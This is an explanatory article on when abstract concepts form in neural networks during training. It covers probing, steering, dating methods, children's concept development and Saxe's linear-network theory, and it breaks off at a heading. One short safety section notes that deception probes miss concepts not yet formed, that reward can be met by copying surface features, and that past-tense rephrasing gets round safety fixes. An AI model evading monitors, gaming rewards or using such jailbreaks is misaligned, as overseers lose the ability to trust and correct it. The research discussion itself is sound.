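# When abstract concepts emerge in neural networks during training and with scale

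## What counts as having a concept, and how its arrival is dated

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. During training it comes to represent general concepts, such as "animal", "true" or "harmful", that nobody put there by hand. These concepts do not all form at once, and researchers try to establish when each one forms, in what order, and whether they could have predicted it. They ask similar questions about size, since a large network may have concepts that a small one lacks. The answers depend heavily on how researchers define having a concept and how they measure time.

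### Networks, training and checkpoints

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The adjustable numbers in these operations are called weights, and a modern language model has billions of them. They start out random, and training adjusts them over many steps. In each step, the network processes a batch of examples, a formula called the loss measures how wrong its outputs were, and an algorithm called gradient descent changes each weight slightly to lower the loss. A language model trains on stretches of text, and its task is next-token prediction, which means giving a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next.

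Language models first train on an enormous body of general text, in a long phase called pretraining. Post-training then uses dialogues, instructions and ratings to turn the text predictor into an assistant. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and a few have published whole series of them, such as those for the Pythia family of language models. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that much AI research ignores this history and studies the finished model as a fixed object rather than as one snapshot of a process.

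Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For every token the model holds a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and each layer adds its own output to that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on what goes on within networks, write the list after layer $\ell$ as a running total:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}(a_k + m_k)$$

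Here $h_0$ is the token's starting list of numbers, $a_k$ is the output of layer $k$'s attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and $m_k$ is the output of its feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The numbers in $h_\ell$ are the network's activity at that point. A representation of a property of the input is the part of this activity that stands for that property.

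### A concept as a direction

Barez and colleagues count something as a concept if it is reusable, meaning that the same piece of information turns up, recognisably, in different contexts. One example is sentiment in film reviews, or whether the writer liked the film. Searching the network's list of activity values for a single number (a "neuron") that goes up for praise and down for complaint mostly fails, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions instead. If the list had only two numbers, each review would be a point on a sheet of paper. If the positive reviews lay mostly to the upper right of the negative ones, an arrow from the centre of the negative cloud to the centre of the positive one would be a concept direction. With thousands of numbers, researchers calculate the direction in the same way, by subtracting the average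 activity over negative reviews from the average over positive ones.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-2 and Pythia models. They wrote template reviews that call a film incredible or horrible and break off at "This movie is", then used five methods to find the sentiment direction, including the subtraction just described. They compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that are the same and 0 for directions at right angles. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the similarity between pairs of methods ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, while a random direction scored 0.02 or less against any of them. The five methods therefore seem to give noisy estimates of the same direction.

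A probe tests whether a property can be read from a network's activity. It is a simple classifier trained on that activity. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activity by a coefficient and adds up the results, so its coefficients define a direction. Steering tests whether that direction affects the model's output, by adding a multiple of it to the activity while the model is writing. When Tigges and colleagues started GPT-2 on a glowing review and pushed its activity towards the negative end of the sentiment direction, the continuations gradually became more negative and stayed fairly coherent. Erasing the direction tests whether the model relies on it. On real one-sentence reviews, this removed 76% of the model's accuracy above chance.

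It is tempting to assume that the best direction for reading is also the best for pushing. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, checked this for sentiment (in Yelp reviews) and truthfulness in three models, using a family of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the two averages and $\Sigma_W$ records how activity varies among texts of the same class. A small $\lambda$ corrects for that variation, which helps a classifier; a very large one gives back the plain difference. The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96–98% of the time, against 60–89% for the plain difference. Steering worked best nearer to the plain difference, in both concepts and all three models, when they held the side effect on unrelated text fixed. For truthfulness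 the gap was wide: the best probe had only 21–64% of the steering effect. For sentiment it was much narrower, and the best probe steered about as well as the plain difference did.

Probes and steering directions both need someone to have thought of the concept and labelled examples of it. Sparse dictionaries do not. The usual kind, the sparse autoencoder, is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the first one's activity out of a very long menu of directions while using only a few at a time. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, for instance, mostly used 64 menu entries for every number in the list and let 32 be active at once. A person or another model then looks at the texts that activate an entry and gives it a name, perhaps "praise for a performance". The menu is not an inventory, though.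 Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 entries on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point, and just 30% of the entries matched. If sentiment is missing from the dictionary for one checkpoint, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it. (A variant called the crosscoder covers several checkpoints with one dictionary, so that researchers can follow an entry through training.)

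### What a probe's score has to beat

A probe is trained, so it can learn the task on its own. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probe on this control task. Nothing in the network corresponds to the random labels, so the probe can predict them only by memorising words. They called the real score minus the control score selectivity. When labelling parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2 on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A larger probe scored almost the same on the real task, 97.3, but 92.8 on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5.

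The other baseline is a network with random weights. It is the more important one for dating a concept's arrival, because every model has random weights at step 0. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) cites a result by Conneau and colleagues in which probes on a random-weight sentence encoder reached 80.7% on film-review sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) ran the comparison on BERT, an older language model, using reviews from the film site IMDb. The probe did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish it at any layer from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. This is probably because a network with random weights still represents different words differently, so a probe can learn that "terrible" goes with bad reviews and "superb" with good ones.

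It would be wrong to read that as BERT having no grasp of sentiment.

The experiment used 1,000 sentences and averaged the activity over each one, and the advantage over random copies grew in the later layers. Random networks also don't always do this well. In *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023), probes for grammatical properties on random models beat the majority guess but fell far short of probes on trained ones. Even so, the IMDb result rules out dating a concept by the first checkpoint where a probe beats chance, because that rule would date sentiment to before training starts.

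Dictionaries need the same check against random-weight models. Heap and colleagues found that dictionaries for random-weight Pythia models often got automated interpretability scores close to those for trained ones. But the entries for random-weight models tended to respond to one particular word, while those for trained models became less tied to single words in later layers.

### Four tests

Saying that a network has the concept of sentiment might mean any of four things. The concept is decodable if a probe can read it, aligned if its direction is the same across contexts, usable if changing it changes the output, and expressed if the model's behaviour shows it. The table applies these four criteria to an imaginary training run with fictional dates.

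| Test | What it means for film reviews | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe sorts unseen reviews better than it does on a random-weight copy | 500 |
| Expressed | After a rave, the model completes "This movie is" with a word of praise | 2,000 |
| Aligned | The direction found in film reviews matches the one found in restaurant reviews | 4,000 |
| Usable | Pushing along the direction turns a rave into a complaint | 20,000 |

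A network could reach the decodable stage by representing "badly acted" and "undercooked" along unrelated directions, each readable by its own probe. Alignment occurs when both phrases shift the network's activity in the same direction, and the cosine between the two directions (the abstraction score) measures the degree of alignment. Alignment can be partial even in a fully trained model. Tigges and colleagues took the best direction from their template reviews and swapped the model's activity along it between positive and negative texts. This reversed the model's prediction every time on the templates, but only 53.5% of the time on real reviews.

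Real training runs show such gaps too, though for other concepts. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed subject–verb agreement (whether "the keys to the cabinet" takes "is" or "are") through 19 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 410 million weights. They dated decodability to step 297 and the improvement in behaviour to step 1,414. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, found that behaviour came before steerability in CrystalCoder. The model could already write angrily when prompted, but steering it towards anger did almost nothing until about 68% of the way through training. They used one fixed steering strength, so a stronger push or a better direction might have worked earlier.

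A model can also have a concept without expressing it in a given output. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give the example of a harassment report that quotes something toxic, which the model sensibly continues with "removed". When they disabled the components of Google's Gemma-2-2B that contributed only to the toxicity probe, the probe's score fell from about 103 to 41, but the next word never changed. Disabling the components that contributed only to the next word changed that word every time, with almost no effect on the probe's score.

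### Clocks, thresholds and gaps

Training steps are the simplest way to date a concept's arrival, but the amount of text in a step depends on the batch size. With batches twice as large, a model has processed twice as much text by step 1,000. Counting tokens corrects for this. Plotting against the loss compares models when they predict the same text equally well, which is useful for comparing sizes, but the loss changes so slowly late in training that late events bunch together. The fraction of training completed is easy to read, but it depends on when the developers chose to stop. For example, agreement appeared in the Pythia model's behaviour at about 1% of training and steering for anger appeared in CrystalCoder at 68%, but these figures are barely comparable because the runs differ in length, data and model.

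Then one has to choose which point on a rising curve is the date. Wang and colleagues took the interval between checkpoints where the measure $M$ rises fastest on a logarithmic time scale, and used its midpoint. For neighbouring checkpoints at steps $a$ and $b$, the speed of the rise and the midpoint are

$$\text{speed} = \frac{M(b)-M(a)}{\log(b/a)} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{midpoint} = \sqrt{ab}$$

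Step 1,414 is therefore less precise than it looks. It is the square root of 1,000 times 2,000, and it means only that behaviour improved fastest somewhere between the checkpoints at those two steps. The 297 is an average of such midpoints over layers. The paper sensibly treats two events as simultaneous if less than half a checkpoint gap separates them. By that rule, decodability coincides with a third event, a peak at step 357 in how strongly the loss acts on the concept's directions. With checkpoints every 15,000 steps, the spacing that She and colleagues used, all three events would have fallen before the first checkpoint.

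The choice of threshold affects the date as much as the spacing does. A rule based only on the last word before the verb predicts agreement correctly 84.7% of the time, and the probe had clearly passed that, at 93%, only after about 1,000 steps. Requiring the probe to beat this rule could therefore put the date well after step 297. The way events are dated can also change their order. Across 12 other concepts in the same model, the first clear peak in the loss signal came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 and tied for one. When Wang and colleagues instead dated the signal by the point where half of it had accumulated, it came first for 4, tied for 5 and came later for 3.

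### Three meanings of "emergence"

Papers use "emergence" for the appearance of a concept during training, as in all the dates above. They also use it for abilities that large finished models have and small ones lack, though whether such abilities appear suddenly with scale is disputed. A concept could emerge gradually during training in a large model and never emerge in a small one, so neither kind of result implies the other.

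The word has a third use, for layers within a single forward pass, which is one trip of an input through the network. In "Don't doubt it", GPT-2's activity at "doubt" starts on the negative side of the sentiment direction and has moved to the positive side by layer 10, as later layers take account of the "don't". Palit and colleagues define a "belief point" as the layer where a probe's average score jumps most, and in Gemma-2-2B they place it at layer 14 for truthfulness and layer 22 for toxicity. They describe this as a difference in when the concepts consolidate, but it is a difference in depth within a trained model and doesn't show which concept formed first in training.

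### Why the date matters for safety

Developers can use a probe as a monitor, for example to flag activity associated with deception. Before the model has formed the relevant concept, the probe cannot detect it, so the absence of flags is not evidence of honesty. The concept must also be aligned across different kinds of text, because the texts the probe is used on will differ from those it was trained on. Post-training also depends on whether the concept has formed. Rewarding honest answers can strengthen a concept of honesty only if the model already has one. Otherwise, gradient descent has to raise the reward some other way, perhaps by making the model copy the surface features of approved answers.

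Biderman and colleagues want researchers to predict a model's properties from early training signals and to intervene during training. One reason is that safety fixes applied afterwards have proved brittle, and rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get round them. The relevant date for a concept's arrival depends on the intervention. For example, steering could not have suppressed anger in CrystalCoder during the first two thirds of training, although the model could already produce angry text for part of that time.

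## How children's concepts differentiate, and the networks built to explain it

Psychologists were studying the order in which children acquire concepts long before language models existed. Many concluded that children learn broad distinctions first, such as animals versus vehicles, and finer ones later. This pattern, called progressive differentiation, also appeared in small neural networks trained on facts about plants and animals. It is very clear in the networks, but the evidence from children is more mixed.

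### Silly sentences

In *Semantic and Conceptual Development* (1979), Frank Keil investigated which kinds of thing children distinguish by testing which sentences they accept as sensible. "The cow is purple" is sensible, though false. "The cow is an hour long" isn't sensible, and neither is "the cow is not an hour long", because cows don't have durations. A child who accepts "the chair is awake" as sensible, whether or not they think it is true, has apparently not separated animals from furniture in this respect.

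Keil found that such distinctions develop in a highly predictable order. The psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland, in their *Précis of Semantic Cognition* (2008), describe this order as running from coarse to fine over the elementary school years. Keil also found a formal constraint on the categories: the sets of things that two predicates can sensibly apply to are either nested or separate. For example, everything that can be awake can also be heavy, but not everything that can be heavy can be awake. The categories therefore form a tree, which gains branches as children develop.

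The ages depend on the test, though. Russell and Hallowell, in *Up and Down the Ontological Tree*, note that young children's knowledge looks very primitive when researchers ask about odd sentences, but well developed when researchers watch how children extend a new word to new objects. The second method uses pictures, so the children may just be matching things that look alike. Odd questions can also mislead children. Jean Piaget asked children whether the sun knows where it is going, and *What preschoolers know about animate and inanimate objects* suggests the children may have thought the interviewer was playing.

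### Toys instead of sentences

Because infants cannot judge sentences, researchers test their concepts with toys. In an object-examination task, an experimenter hands an infant several toys of one kind and then one of another kind. If the infant examines the last toy for longer, that suggests the infant noticed the change of category. *Concept formation in infancy* (Mandler and McDonough, 1993) found that 9- and 11-month-olds distinguished animals from vehicles but did not distinguish dogs from rabbits, or even dogs from fish. At 7 months the results were similar but weaker. The infants also distinguished toy birds from toy aeroplanes with the same texture and outstretched wings, so shape doesn't explain the broad distinction.

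Vehicles were an exception. Infants who treated a dog and a fish alike still distinguished cars from motorcycles and from aeroplanes. The experiments found no stage at which infants had a broad category of vehicles without its subdivisions.

In *Advancing Downward to the Basic Level* (2000), Mandler and McDonough tested older children by seeing which objects they used to imitate an event. The experimenter washed a toy plate in a toy sink, took the sink away, and gave the child the plate with two new objects, another sink and a bathtub. A child who washes the plate in the bathtub has presumably understood the event in fairly general terms. The table gives the percentage of events in which the child chose the right object first, and then the percentage in which the child chose the wrong one first. In the remaining events, the child did not imitate what the experimenter did.

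| Age | Household objects | Vehicles | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 28 / 41 | 32 / 7 | 50 / 13 |
| 19 months | 69 / 25 | 82 / 13 | 50 / 50 |
| 24 months | 75 / 25 | 88 / 7 | 82 / 7 |

Mandler and McDonough conclude that 14-month-olds did not make these finer distinctions in any of the three domains, and that distinctions among animals came last. The household column fits this well. In a control experiment with less similar alternatives, 14-month-olds chose correctly 66% of the time and wrongly 12%, so they could do the task. The animal column is harder to interpret, since the 14-month-olds seem to do better than the 19-month-olds. The household experiment had only eight children at each age, and each child saw just two animal events and two vehicle events, so it would be unwise to rely on any single cell.

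### The middle level

A well-known body of work points to a different starting place. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, argued that one level of a hierarchy is special, and called it the basic level. It is usually in the middle: "chair", as opposed to "furniture" above it and "kitchen chair" below. They defined it through cue validity, which is how well an attribute predicts a category. For a whole category $c$ they added this up over the category's attributes $x$:

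$$V(c) = \sum_{x} P(c \mid x)$$

The sum is highest for "chair". It is low for "furniture" because pieces of furniture share few attributes. Kitchen chairs share many, but other chairs have most of them too, so each attribute predicts "kitchen chair" poorly.

Rosch and colleagues tested recognition by having 45 students hear a name and then decide whether a picture matched it. Correct matches took an average of 535 milliseconds for basic names, 591 for broader ones and 659 for narrower ones. They left out plants and animals because it was unclear which level was basic for them, and because most students could not identify anything more specific than a tree or a fish. The pictures therefore included no birds, although "bird" is a common example of a basic category. Rosch and colleagues had originally listed "bird" as a broad category above "eagle" and "sparrow".

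They also asked children which two of three pictures were the same kind of thing. Three-year-olds were right 99% of the time when the matching pair came from one basic category (two cats, shown with a car, for example) and 55% of the time when the pair shared only a broad category (a cat and a dog, shown with a car). By age four the scores were 100% and 96%. Two cats were therefore easier to pair than a cat and a dog, but this doesn't show that the three-year-olds could tell cats from dogs, because the odd picture out always came from the other broad category. A child could pair the cats by telling animals from vehicles, or by noticing that the cats looked alike.

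The evidence on first words is more direct. Rosch and colleagues report that children learn basic names earliest, though their own test used the speech records of a single girl, Sarah. Rogers and McClelland accept the finding as robust because of other studies, but argue that it doesn't show the order in which children form concepts. The infants in the toy experiments distinguish broad categories at 7 to 9 months, before they name anything. By the time children start talking, they already represent dogs and cats as quite different, and the order in which they learn words reflects whatever makes a word easy to learn at that point.

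That seems right about naming, and speed is an even weaker guide to the order of learning. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts identified things in their own field as fast at the narrower level as at the basic one, though they presumably had not learned the narrower categories first.

### Categories at two months

Younger infants pose a harder problem for a strict broad-to-fine order. Studies reviewed in *Infants rapid learning about self propelled objects* found that by 3 to 4 months, infants shown photographs can form fine categories, such as cats and dogs, as well as broad ones, such as animals and furniture. Rogers and McClelland reply that the finer categories appear only when the pictures within a category look much alike and the two categories look different. The infants may have picked up the resemblance during the experiment.

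Researchers can now use brain imaging to look for infants' categories without relying on behaviour. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, scanned awake infants while they watched three pictures each of 12 kinds of thing, including cats, birds, trees and shopping carts. They obtained usable data from 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds. They compared the brain's responses to every pair of pictures to test whether the responses were more similar when both pictures came from the same category.

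In the ventral visual cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that handles object recognition, the basic categories and the split between animate and inanimate things were both present at two months, to about the same degree. The split then became much sharper. Its correlation with the brain data, after controlling for size, colour and two aspects of shape, rose from 0.20 at two months to 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. In looking-time studies, infants are not sensitive to this split until about 10 months, so in the terms used for networks, the distinction is decodable from brain activity long before it is expressed in behaviour.

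The broad category strengthens over the first year, but there is no sign that it comes first. Defenders of the broad-to-fine order can still say that these are visual categories, and that an infant whose brain responds alike to three cats may have no idea what cats do. Mandler and McDonough draw this distinction between seeing a difference and treating it as meaningful. The distinction is reasonable, and the results with toy birds and aeroplanes give it some support. But it means that the broad-to-fine order describes only what infants infer about things, at least for animals and household objects, and not everything their brains represent.

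### Rumelhart's network

The networks grew out of Ross Quillian's 1960s proposal that people store facts in a tree. As McClelland and Rogers explain in *The Parallel Distributed Processing Approach to Semantic Cognition*, a fact true of all living things is stored once at the top, facts true only of animals are stored one level down, and so on. To check whether a canary can grow, a person starts at "canary" and moves up the tree until reaching the fact. David Rumelhart wanted to know whether a neural network could learn the same facts without a built-in tree.

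His network has two sets of inputs. One has a unit (an artificial neuron) for each of eight items: pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon. The other has a unit for each of four relations: "is a", "is", "can" and "has". Each output unit represents one attribute. When "canary" and "can" are on, the network should turn on only "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". The training set contains every fact about the eight items that follows from the tree.

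Each item unit connects to a layer of eight representation units. These connect to another layer, which also receives the relation and connects to the attribute units. Each item is represented in the input by a different unit switched on, so the input makes a canary no more like a robin than like a rose. Any similarity between the representations of canary and robin must come from learning that they share attributes.

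*Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2004) used variants of this network to account for a wide range of findings about children and adults. To simulate differentiation, Rogers and McClelland stopped training at intervals and recorded the activity of the eight representation units for each item. After 50 epochs (passes through the training set), the patterns for the eight items were nearly identical, and their slight differences followed no clear order. By epoch 100, the plants had separated from the animals, but an oak was still closer to a rose than to a pine. By epoch 150, the trees had separated from the flowers and the birds from the fish. Individual items separated last. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) later derived the same order mathematically for a simpler kind of network.

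### Why the broad split comes first

At the start of training the weights are small and random, so all eight items produce almost the same activity, and whatever the network learns about one item carries over to the others. Training on "canary can move" also raises "move" for the robin, the salmon and the sunfish. That is correct for all of them, so the weight changes add up. Training on "canary can sing" also raises "sing" for the other animals, where it is wrong, and training on those animals reverses the change. Rogers and McClelland call the first case coherent covariation, in which groups of attributes that occur together across many items change the weights in a consistent direction. The changes from one-off attributes largely cancel out.

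This explains why the outputs learn common attributes first, but the representations also have to move apart in stages. The error at each output travels backwards through the same weights that carry activity forwards. Leaving out the intermediate layer and some scaling factors, the push on representation unit $j$ is

$$\Delta r_j \propto \sum_k \delta_k\, w_{kj}$$

where $\delta_k$ is the error on attribute $k$ and $w_{kj}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to that attribute. If $w_{kj}$ is close to zero, even a large error on "sing" barely moves the representation. Once the weights for "move" have begun to grow, errors on "move" get through and drive plants and animals further apart, which in turn makes "move" easier to predict. The feedback gives each split a slow start and then a rapid phase. Birds and fish go through the same process later, because fewer items and attributes support that split.

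Not every network does this. Rogers and McClelland stress that the initial weights must be small, so that all items start out alike, and that errors from all the attributes must converge on the same set of weights. The designs they examined without that convergence were not sensitive to coherent covariation. They also report simulations with a suitable design in which the network learned basic names before general ones, even though its representations had separated the general categories first.

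### Losing concepts

Semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and things mean, roughly reverses the order in which children learn distinctions. Patients tend to lose fine distinctions before broad ones. A patient may first be unable to tell a canary from a robin, later call both birds, and later still know only that they are animals.

Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues modelled this kind of deterioration with a related network that learns to link what objects look like with words for them. The layout of a trained network's representations suggests why fine distinctions should be lost first. Canary and robin have very similar patterns of activity, so a little random damage is enough to confuse them, but it takes far more to make a canary's pattern look like an oak's. This explanation depends only on the finished layout, so a network that learned the fine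 distinctions first but ended up with the same layout should fail in the same order. The dementia evidence therefore supports the theory's account of how adults store concepts more than its account of how children acquire them.

### What the likeness can show

Rogers and McClelland were arguing against researchers who think children need some inborn knowledge of a domain, such as living things, before they can learn about it. Part of those researchers' case was that no known learning procedure seemed able to produce what children do. A network that starts with random weights and still learns broad categories before fine ones is a good answer to that argument, at least for this pattern, because it uses only one general learning mechanism.

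However, it is enough given the right data. The training facts came from a neat tree in which members of each broad category share many attributes, and the network received each attribute already separated and labelled. Infants receive sights and sounds, and researchers would have to measure whether their experience has the same structure.

The likeness also doesn't show that children learn in this way. Two systems can follow the same order for different reasons, and a child with inborn expectations about animals might also tell them apart from other things early. O'Doherty and colleagues found that a vision network trained on images matched the brain activity of two-month-olds better than an untrained copy did. They leave open whether the infants had learned their categories in two months or were born with some of the structure. If they were born with it, a model of a baby shouldn't start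 from small random weights.

The toy vehicles would test the network's account better than another match in overall order would. The account implies that infants separate cars from motorcycles early if the two have clearly different sets of properties in the infants' experience, and late if they don't. But without a record of what the infants had seen, either result fits the account.

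## Why deep linear networks learn broad distinctions first

Broad distinctions formed before fine ones in Rogers and McClelland's simulations, but a simulation doesn't show how much of that order comes from the network and how much from the training facts. Saxe and colleagues worked this out for a simpler network whose learning they could solve exactly. That network learns the strongest distinctions in its training data first, and the strength of each distinction can be calculated before training starts.

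### The network and its equations

The network has input units, a hidden layer and output units. One matrix of weights, $W^1$, connects the inputs to the hidden layer, and another, $W^2$, connects the hidden layer to the outputs. For an input $x$, the hidden activity is $h = W^1x$ and the output is

$$\hat{y} = W^2W^1x$$

The network is linear because each unit only adds up its weighted inputs. Practical networks also apply a nonlinear function at each unit, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Without such a function, the extra layer doesn't let the network compute anything new, because $W^2W^1$ is itself a matrix that a one-layer network could use as its weights. But the extra layer changes how the network learns.

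Training lowers the squared error between the output $\hat{y}$ and the correct answer $y$. After one example, gradient descent with learning rate $\lambda$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta W^1 = \lambda\, W^{2\top}(y-\hat{y})\,x^\top \qquad \Delta W^2 = \lambda\,(y-\hat{y})\,h^\top$$

If $\lambda$ is small, the weights barely move during one pass through the data, so the changes from all the examples simply add up:

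$$\tau\frac{dW^1}{dt} = W^{2\top}\left(\Sigma^{yx} - W^2W^1\Sigma^x\right) \qquad \tau\frac{dW^2}{dt} = \left(\Sigma^{yx} - W^2W^1\Sigma^x\right)W^{1\top}$$

Here $\Sigma^{yx}$ is the sum of $yx^\top$ over the examples and $\Sigma^x$ is the sum of $xx^\top$. Time $t$ counts passes through the examples and $\tau = 1/\lambda$, so with a learning rate of 0.01, one $\tau$ is 100 passes. (Saxe and colleagues use averages instead of sums, which changes the units but not the order of learning.) Learning depends on the examples only through these two sums, which describe which inputs go with which outputs and which inputs go with each other.

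### Four living things

Take a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. As in Rumelhart's network, each item has its own input unit (a "one-hot" input). That makes $\Sigma^x$ the identity matrix and $\Sigma^{yx}$ a plain table of facts, with 1 where an item has a property and 0 where it doesn't:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
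|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any such table as a sum of simple patterns:

$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u^\alpha v^{\alpha\top}$$

Each term in the sum is a mode. The vector $v^\alpha$ places every item along some distinction, $u^\alpha$ shows which properties go with that distinction, and the singular value $s_\alpha$ is the distinction's strength.

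For these four items, the singular values follow from counting shared properties. Each item has three properties and shares two of them with the other member of its kingdom and one with each member of the other kingdom. The mode for all living things gives the four items equal positions, so its squared singular value is $3+2+1+1 = 7$. The animal–plant mode gives the plants the opposite sign from the animals, so its squared singular value is $3+2-1-1 = 3$. The canary–salmon mode gives those two animals opposite signs and the plants zero, so its squared singular value is $3-2 = 1$, and the same calculation gives 1 for the oak–rose mode. The singular values are therefore $\sqrt7$, $\sqrt3$, 1 and 1.

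### How each mode grows

Saxe and colleagues assume that the weights are already lined up with these modes, so each mode grows independently. Small random weights are only roughly lined up, but the mismatches fade, and in simulations the formula closely matched networks that started with such weights.

Let $c$ be the strength of a mode in $W^1$ and $d$ its strength in $W^2$. The two equations become

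$$\tau\frac{dc}{dt} = d\,(s-cd) \qquad \tau\frac{dd}{dt} = c\,(s-cd)$$

If $c$ and $d$ start out equal, they stay equal, and the strength of the mode in the whole network, $a = cd$, follows

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s-a)$$

Growth is slow at first because $a$ is small, then fast, then slow again as $a$ approaches its final value $s$. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a(0)}$$

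and the time it takes to go from a small starting value $\varepsilon$ to within $\varepsilon$ of the final value is approximately

$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

The $1/s$ in front makes the network learn strong modes quickly. It comes from feedback between the layers, since each layer's size sets how fast the other changes. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) call this the dynamical feedback principle in *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* and argue that it also explains much of what happens in larger networks.

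A one-layer network has no such feedback. Its modes follow $\tau\, db/dt = s-b$, and they take $\tau\ln(s/\varepsilon)$, without the $1/s$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two formulas give these times:

| Mode | Singular value | Two layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All living things | 2.65 | 2.1τ | 5.6τ |
| Animal or plant | 1.73 | 3.0τ | 5.2τ |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | 4.6τ | 4.6τ |
| Oak or rose | 1 | 4.6τ | 4.6τ |

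In a one-layer network that starts from zero, all four modes reach any given fraction of their final values at the same time. The order in the last column looks reversed only because the strong modes have further to go to get within 0.01 of their final values.

The two-layer network's stages overlap more than its column suggests. At 1.75τ, the living-things mode is at 98% of its final strength, the animal–plant mode is at 71%, and the canary–salmon mode is already at 25%. Smaller initial weights make the stages sharper because they lengthen the wait before each mode rises but not the rise itself, which then takes up a smaller share of the total time.

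The same formula describes the hidden layer. Up to a rotation, item $i$ has the coordinate $\sqrt{a_\alpha}\,v_i^\alpha$ along mode $\alpha$. At the start, the canary is as far from the oak as from the salmon. By 1.5τ it is about 1.8 times as far from the oak as from the salmon, and by the end only 1.2 times. So the broad split is most pronounced partway through training, before the finer distinctions are fully learned. This progressive differentiation follows from the data, with nothing adjusted to fit it.

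### Larger trees

Four hand-picked items don't prove much, so Saxe and colleagues generated properties by a process that resembles evolution. Each property starts at the root of a tree with a random value of +1 or −1 and passes down the branches, with a small chance of flipping at each one. Items that split off from each other recently end up more alike. Saxe and colleagues proved that in a regular tree of this kind, broader distinctions always have larger singular values. For example, in a tree with eight items, two branches at each fork and a 15% chance of a flip, the singular value for the broadest split is about 1.7 times that for the finest.

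When each fork has many branches, the learning time for level $l$ of the tree is proportional to

$$\sqrt{M_l/\Delta_l}$$

where $M_l$ is the number of branches at that level and $\Delta_l$ is the extra similarity between items whose last common ancestor is there instead of one level higher. Since $M_l$ multiplies at every level, learning times grow exponentially with depth in the tree.

A mode's strength determines when it is learned, and generality matters only because it affects strength. Some other datasets have modes that don't form a tree. For example, if the canary and the rose are both brightly coloured, adding that property to the table replaces the two fine modes with a bright–dull mode, of strength 1.36, and a mode that groups the canary with the oak. This changes which categories the salmon belongs to, although its own properties are the same.

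### Temporary false beliefs

Children sometimes believe things that nobody has told them and that they could not have observed, such as that worms have bones. Partway through training, the two-layer network makes mistakes of this kind. Its prediction that salmon fly is the sum of three contributions,

$$\frac{a_1}{4\sqrt7} + \frac{a_2}{4\sqrt3} - \frac{a_3}{2}$$

from the living-things, animal–plant and canary–salmon modes in turn. When the network has learned only the first mode, the prediction is 0.25, because one living thing in four flies. Adding the animal–plant mode brings it to 0.5, because one of the two animals flies. That is a sensible guess about something the network can identify only as an animal. The canary–salmon mode then takes the prediction back down to 0.

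The peak prediction approaches 0.5 as the initial weights shrink. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the modes overlap so much that the peak is only about 0.30, at around 1.8τ, and with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ it is about 0.43. The total error over all items and properties never rises during this time, even though the error on this one fact does. A one-layer network has no such phase, because each of its predictions moves steadily towards the correct value.

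New facts spread too widely for the same reason. Suppose the network learns that the canary has some new property by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to that property. How strongly it then predicts the property for another item $j$ depends on how similar the hidden activity is:

$$\hat{y}_j = \frac{h_j \cdot h_{\text{canary}}}{\lVert h_{\text{canary}}\rVert^2}$$

If the network learns the fact at time τ, this gives 0.82 for the salmon and 0.56 for the oak. After training, the values are 0.37 and 0.14. Saxe and colleagues compare this with studies in which younger children extend a new fact to distantly related things, while older children extend it only to closely related ones.

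### Categories too weak to learn

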